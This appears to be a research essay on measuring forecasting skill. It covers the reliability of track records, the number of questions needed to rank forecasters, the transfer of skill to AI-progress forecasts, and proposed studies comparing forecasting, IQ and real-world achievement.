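In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with their accuracy the next, and roughly 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) takes both figures from *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015).

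Keeping 70% of superforecasters in the top 2% is surprisingly high for a year-to-year correlation of 0.65. If scores followed a bell curve, that correlation would keep only about 27% of them there, and keeping 70% would take a correlation of about 0.95. Scores may not follow a bell curve at the extremes, which could explain part of the gap, but better working conditions probably helped too. The organisers put each year's superforecasters into elite teams. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that these teams shared more information than ordinary ones and examined their successes and failures in more depth. It takes the superforecasters' continued success as a sign that skill, and not only luck, had put them at the top. That is reasonable, but some of their later accuracy may have come from the teams. Organisers could find out how much by randomly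 assigning half of the best forecasters to elite teams and leaving the rest where they were.

Atanasov and Himmelstein list several other estimates from the same project:

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on two random halves of the questions | 0.75 |
| Accuracy ranks, seasons 2 and 3 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy ranks, seasons 3 and 4 | 0.44 |
| Prediction-market earnings ranks, seasons 2 and 3 | 0.25 |
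| Prediction-market earnings ranks, seasons 3 and 4 | 0.18 |

The random halves cover the same months, so someone who was ill or busy for part of that time did worse in both halves. When ranks from different seasons are compared, such an interruption lowers only one of them. Kokotajlo suspects that changes in volunteers' lives make forecasting skill look less stable than it is.

Market earnings were the least stable, which makes exploitation hard to measure by profit. If a season's earnings have a reliability of 0.2 and an IQ test has one of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would appear as 0.6 × √(0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.25.

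Even a short record contains some information. After 25 questions had closed, of which forecasters had attempted an average of 15, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The two groups still differed in accuracy by an average of 0.54 standard deviations on the remaining 174 questions, whereas we would expect no gap if the early difference had been due to luck alone.

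*Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a study of public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports minimal correlation between people's results in its first and second tournaments. This apparent counterexample is weak evidence because only nine people took part in both, and with nine people a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

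Forecasting skill therefore lasts for at least a year or two. IQ is far more stable. For the Scots who took the same test at 11 and in their late seventies, the two scores correlated about as strongly as the project's forecasting scores did over one year.

### How many questions it takes

The mathematics department at the University of York runs prediction tournaments for football championships. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes winning the 2010 World Cup tournament by a margin of 0.002 on the Brier score. The runner-up, his head of department, had just copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay calculates that over 64 matches, a forecaster would need to win by about 0.02 for it to be almost certain that they were the best, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

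A standard formula gives the number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart. Let d be the true gap between their average Brier scores, and let s be the standard deviation of the gap from one question to the next. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level,

number of questions = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s / d]².

With s = 0.15 and d = 0.02, this comes to 21², or about 440 questions. MacKay's algebra implies that a standard deviation of 0.15 is typical of two people whose forecasts usually differ by about 15 percentage points. A gap of 0.02 is not trivial, since a forecaster loses that much by being 14 percentage points away from the true probability on every question.

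| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,764 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.04 | 110 |
| 0.05 | 71 |

A gap of 0.04 is about the difference between superforecasters and ordinary people on ForecastBench. The figure of 110 questions agrees well with *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which estimates that it takes around 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Separating two good forecasters takes much longer. The Good Judgment Project asked 199 questions in two years, so at that pace 440 questions would take more than four years.

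*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reports similar results from simulations that compare a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, with others whose forecasts contain random errors. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill reached statistical significance less than half the time. In tournaments of 50 questions, the worst of the simulated forecasters beat the perfect one about 8% of the time.

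All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about the same war are not, because someone who misjudges the war will probably get most of them wrong. If the gaps on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.01 reduces 440 questions to the equivalent of 82, and no number of questions would ever be worth more than 100.

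A study of forecasting and achievement needs a reasonably reliable ranking of several hundred people, but it doesn't need to settle which of any two is better. The Good Judgment Project's scores had a reliability of 0.88, and its forecasters attempted 121 questions on average. The usual formula for estimating the reliability of a shorter test gives about 0.75 for 50 questions and 0.60 for 25.

Researchers can also rank people before any outcomes are known by measuring how close each person's forecasts are to the average forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study in which these "proxy scores" correlated at 0.44 with accuracy on other questions. That is good for a method that needs no outcomes, but the method penalises anyone who correctly sees what the crowd has missed. This makes proxy scores unsuitable for a test meant to explain exceptional founders and scientists.

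### Making records comparable

Suppose one forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.06 on easy questions, where other people average 0.05, and another gets 0.20 on hard questions, where others average 0.25. The first has the better raw score, but the second did better than other people on the same questions. Mellers and colleagues therefore compared scores within each question.

This correction underrates the best forecasters if they tend to choose the hardest questions, because they are then compared with a stronger field. Item response models address this by estimating the difficulty of each question and the skill of each person together, much as chess ratings allow for the strength of a player's opponents. They can also allow for how close to the deadline someone made a forecast.

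Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, apply a model of this kind to 1,194 people who forecast quantities such as food-price inflation. They first divide each error by how much the quantity has varied in the past, so that dollars and percentages become comparable. In their model,

spread of a person's errors = typical spread for that question / e^(a × θ),

where θ is again the person's skill and a is how sharply the question separates people. If a is 0.5, the errors of someone one standard deviation above average have 61% of the typical spread, and those of someone one standard deviation below have 165%. Setti and colleagues found that θ predicted accuracy on other questions well. The advantage over simpler methods may be small, though. In the two later seasons that Atanasov and Himmelstein list, scores from item response models were no more stable than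 simpler adjusted scores.

None of these methods makes scores from unrelated tournaments comparable. MacKay shows why dividing by a baseline fails. Always forecasting the average chance of rain gives a Brier score of 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 in a town where it rains on one day in ten. An improvement of 0.01 is 4% of the first baseline and 11% of the second, so the same gain looks almost three times as large in the drier town.

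Letting people choose their questions creates another problem. The Good Judgment Project gave volunteers their group's average score on any question they skipped, so they had a reason to answer only where they thought they knew more than others. (Mellers and colleagues left these filled-in scores out of their analysis.) Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, examined whether good and bad forecasters choose different questions, which would make the choices evidence of ability. *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* suggests assigning everyone a broad range of topics at first, then some questions outside their apparent expertise. Assigned questions are better for testing general intelligence. But knowing which questions to skip is valuable in business and investing, so researchers should also let people choose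 some questions and score those separately.

Researchers would also need to account for effort. They could have the same people make forecasts in a short supervised session and over a long tournament, and report their hours, to see how much of a long track record comes from persistence.

Prizes can also distort forecasts. MacKay points out that if only the winner gets a reward, people just behind the leader near the end have an incentive to exaggerate their forecasts in the hope of getting lucky. When York switched to the log score, some players made forecasts with complete certainty towards the end, were wrong, and finished on minus infinity. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of this problem by paying the same amount to everyone who answered enough questions, though it also published leaderboards.

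### Do good forecasters do well in other fields?

A forecasting record is much better evidence of intelligence if the skill carries over to new subjects. It largely does within geopolitics. Mellers and colleagues found that people who did well on one region, type of question or time span tended to do well on the others, and that a single factor captured much of the variation. The link was weaker among the experts in Tetlock's earlier study. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the correlation between these experts' performance inside and outside their specialty was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for telling apart events that happened from events that didn't.

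*How generalizable is good judgment?* found that superforecasters also did as well as or better than other people on several laboratory tasks. In one, people read statements such as "It is likely that China will seize control of a certain reef" and gave the probability they took "likely" to mean. A consistent judge gives "likely" about the same number whatever the event. Other tasks tested Bayesian reasoning and whether people would order a medical test that couldn't change the treatment. But the ordinary forecasters in the comparison had received no training in probability and had worked alone, so the superforecasters' advantage may partly reflect what they had learned.

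Recent forecasts about AI are a harder test because the field has changed so fast. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

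Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

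This failure of transfer weakens any claim that an excellent record on elections and wars proves general foresight. Assuming that things will stay much as they are often works in geopolitics, but it works badly when a technology improves exponentially. Todd made a related mistake. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends.

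The evidence is weaker than the number of missed forecasts suggests, though. Almost all of the misses happened because AI improved faster than people expected. If ten such questions correlate at 0.5 with one another, they provide less evidence than two independent questions. If progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would probably have looked like better forecasters than the company leaders. Todd also compares whole groups, so his results can't show whether the best geopolitical forecasters did better or worse on AI than other superforecasters did. A study could test this by giving the same people questions on politics, AI, medicine and business.

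### Following people's careers

The most direct way to test whether forecasting skill is more than IQ would be to give several hundred people a full battery of mental tests, collect a year of their forecasts on assigned questions, and look at their income, job performance or inventions five or ten years later. The forecasts have to come before the success, because success can also improve forecasts by bringing better-informed friends and more free time.

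Suppose the correlations turned out as follows. Achievement correlates at 0.30 with IQ and 0.35 with forecasting, and IQ and forecasting correlate at 0.60 with each other. The share of the variance in achievement that the two explain together is

(0.30² + 0.35² − 2 × 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) ≈ 0.135.

| What the researchers know about each person | Variance in achievement explained |
|---|---|
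| IQ only | 9% |
| Forecasting only | 12.3% |
| Both | 13.5% |

In this invented case, adding forecasting to IQ explains about 4.5 percentage points more of the variance in achievement, while adding IQ to forecasting explains only 1.3 more. If forecasting were related to achievement only through IQ, their correlation would be 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, and forecasting would add nothing to IQ as a predictor. A study would need about 150 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 4.5-point increase.

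As with the probability tasks, a noisy IQ test could make forecasting seem to add something beyond intelligence when it doesn't. Suppose forecasting and achievement are related only because both depend on g, and the IQ test still correlates at 0.60 with forecasting and 0.30 with achievement. If the test correlates with g at 0.9, as a full battery does, adding forecasting raises the explained variance in achievement from 9% to only 9.3%. If it is a short test that correlates with g at 0.7, adding forecasting raises the figure to about 14.5%, which is more than in the invented result.

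Merkle and colleagues already have forecasts and results from a long battery of cognitive tests for more than a thousand people, and researchers could follow those people's careers. The group also notes that its model could be extended to several kinds of proficiency. A test of these claims would need that extension to separate skill with probabilities from IQ.

If forecasting did add something, researchers would also need to find out what it was. They could add hours spent forecasting and a measure of conscientiousness to the model. If the gain of 4.5 points then vanished, the track record would have been useful mainly as a sign of diligence.

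### Letting people act on each other's forecasts

Ordinary results can't separate prediction from exploitation, because most people act on their own forecasts. An experiment could separate them by having people swap. Suppose Nadia and Omar each manage an investment fund in a simulation, once with their own forecasts and once with the other's. Their returns are:

| Who decides | With Nadia's forecasts | With Omar's forecasts |
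|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10% | 4% |
| Omar | 18% | 9% |

When they use their own forecasts, Nadia and Omar look almost equally good, at 10% and 9%. Swapping forecasts shows that Nadia is the better forecaster and Omar makes better use of forecasts. Her forecasts add 6 points when she decides and 9 when he does, so each skill adds more when combined with the other.

A real experiment would need many people, each making decisions using forecasts from several others, presented in random order. It should hide the forecasters' names but show their past accuracy, because people need to know how far to trust a probability before they can sensibly bet on it. In a simulation, researchers could also give everyone the true probabilities. Any consistent differences that remained would come from how people used the forecasts, including any predictions they made about things the forecasts didn't cover.

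The choice of task matters as much as the experiment's design. Gu and colleagues' simulations show that the same forecasts can produce anything from a 39% gain to total ruin, depending on how a trader stakes money. But traders choose from a fixed list of bets. To test whether people can think of actions themselves, as Chen's olive-press investor did, the experiment would need a task closer to running a business, perhaps in a strategy game. Nobody would know beforehand which forecasts the decision-makers needed, so instead of receiving a list, they could ask the forecaster a limited number of questions. Choosing good questions would count as part of using forecasts well.

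### Scoring predictions about one's own decisions

Tournament questions are mostly about events that the forecaster can't influence, while people's success depends heavily on foreseeing the effects of their own actions. Before each important decision, researchers could therefore ask managers, investors or founders to write down how likely various results are if they go ahead. The researchers would seal the forecasts and score them later. Such a record would have shown what Musk privately expected of his companies, which his public deadlines don't show.

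If the study scored only accuracy, a manager could earn a perfect Brier score by giving a project no chance of success and then neglecting it. The study would therefore also have to record how well each decision turned out, by standards the person had set beforehand. It would also help to get a forecast from an outsider with the same information. A founder whose forecasts are consistently more accurate than the outsider's knows something about the company or about themselves that the outsider doesn't.

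Forecasts about a rejected option are hard to test, like other conditional forecasts, because nobody finds out what would have happened. For small, frequent decisions, choosing between the options by coin toss can solve this. Suppose a manager expects 70% of customers to renew their contracts if they get a discount and 50% if they get free technical support. The discount costs more, so the manager isn't sure which is better. Tossing a coin to decide which offer each customer gets would test both forecasts. With about 90 customers in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a real 20-point difference.

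Founders can't decide at random whether to start a rocket company, and each makes too few large decisions to be judged individually. If 300 founders each recorded forecasts for ten decisions, the resulting 3,000 forecasts could show whether those who predicted the consequences of their decisions more accurately went on to do better, though they couldn't identify the best founder.

### What each view predicts

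| Test | Intelligence is accurate prediction | Intelligence is success in acting | Mental tests already measure intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ, forecasting and later achievement | Forecasting adds a lot to IQ, and IQ adds little to forecasting | A measure of decision-making adds more than either | Forecasting adds almost nothing to a full IQ battery |
| Acting on each other's forecasts | Results depend mostly on whose forecasts people use | Results depend heavily on who decides, even with true probabilities | People with higher IQs do better in both roles, and little else about them matters |
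| Forecasts about one's own decisions | Accuracy goes with both tournament scores and good results | People with equally accurate forecasts still get very different results | IQ predicts both accuracy and results, and accuracy adds little |

The prediction view would be harder to defend if people with the same true probabilities consistently got very different results. Its defenders could reply that those people still differed in how well they predicted payoffs or other people's reactions. Forecasts about their own decisions would test this reply. If people foresaw the consequences of their choices equally well and some still chose much worse by their own standards, something other than prediction would have to explain the difference. A less damaging result would be that accuracy about one's own decisions matters a great deal but is only weakly related to tournament scores. That would fit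 Tjøstheim and Stephens's theory but not Musk's advice to judge people by their predictions, unless he meant predictions that tournaments don't collect.

The case for emphasising action would suffer most if giving people the true probabilities made them about equally successful, even in open-ended tasks where they had to devise their own plans. Exploiting forecasts would then be a minor skill that most people already have. The same result in a prediction market would be much weaker evidence against that case, because using a forecast well there takes only one line of arithmetic.

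The view that IQ is sufficient would be weakened if forecasting skill clearly improved predictions of achievement in a broad sample, beyond what a full IQ battery and a record of people's effort could predict. Defenders of that view might reply that the extra information reflected knowledge or diligence rather than intelligence. They could be right, but they should say before the study which kinds of extra information would change their minds. If forecasting added nothing under the same conditions, it would be hard to keep calling it a better measure than IQ.

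People on every side can explain away an unwelcome result if their predictions were vague enough. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%, and that people whose forecasts fail often say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. The paper recommends tournaments partly because they let people with opposing views compare track records. Supporters of the rival measures could do the same by publishing the probability they give to each possible result of these studies before the data come in.
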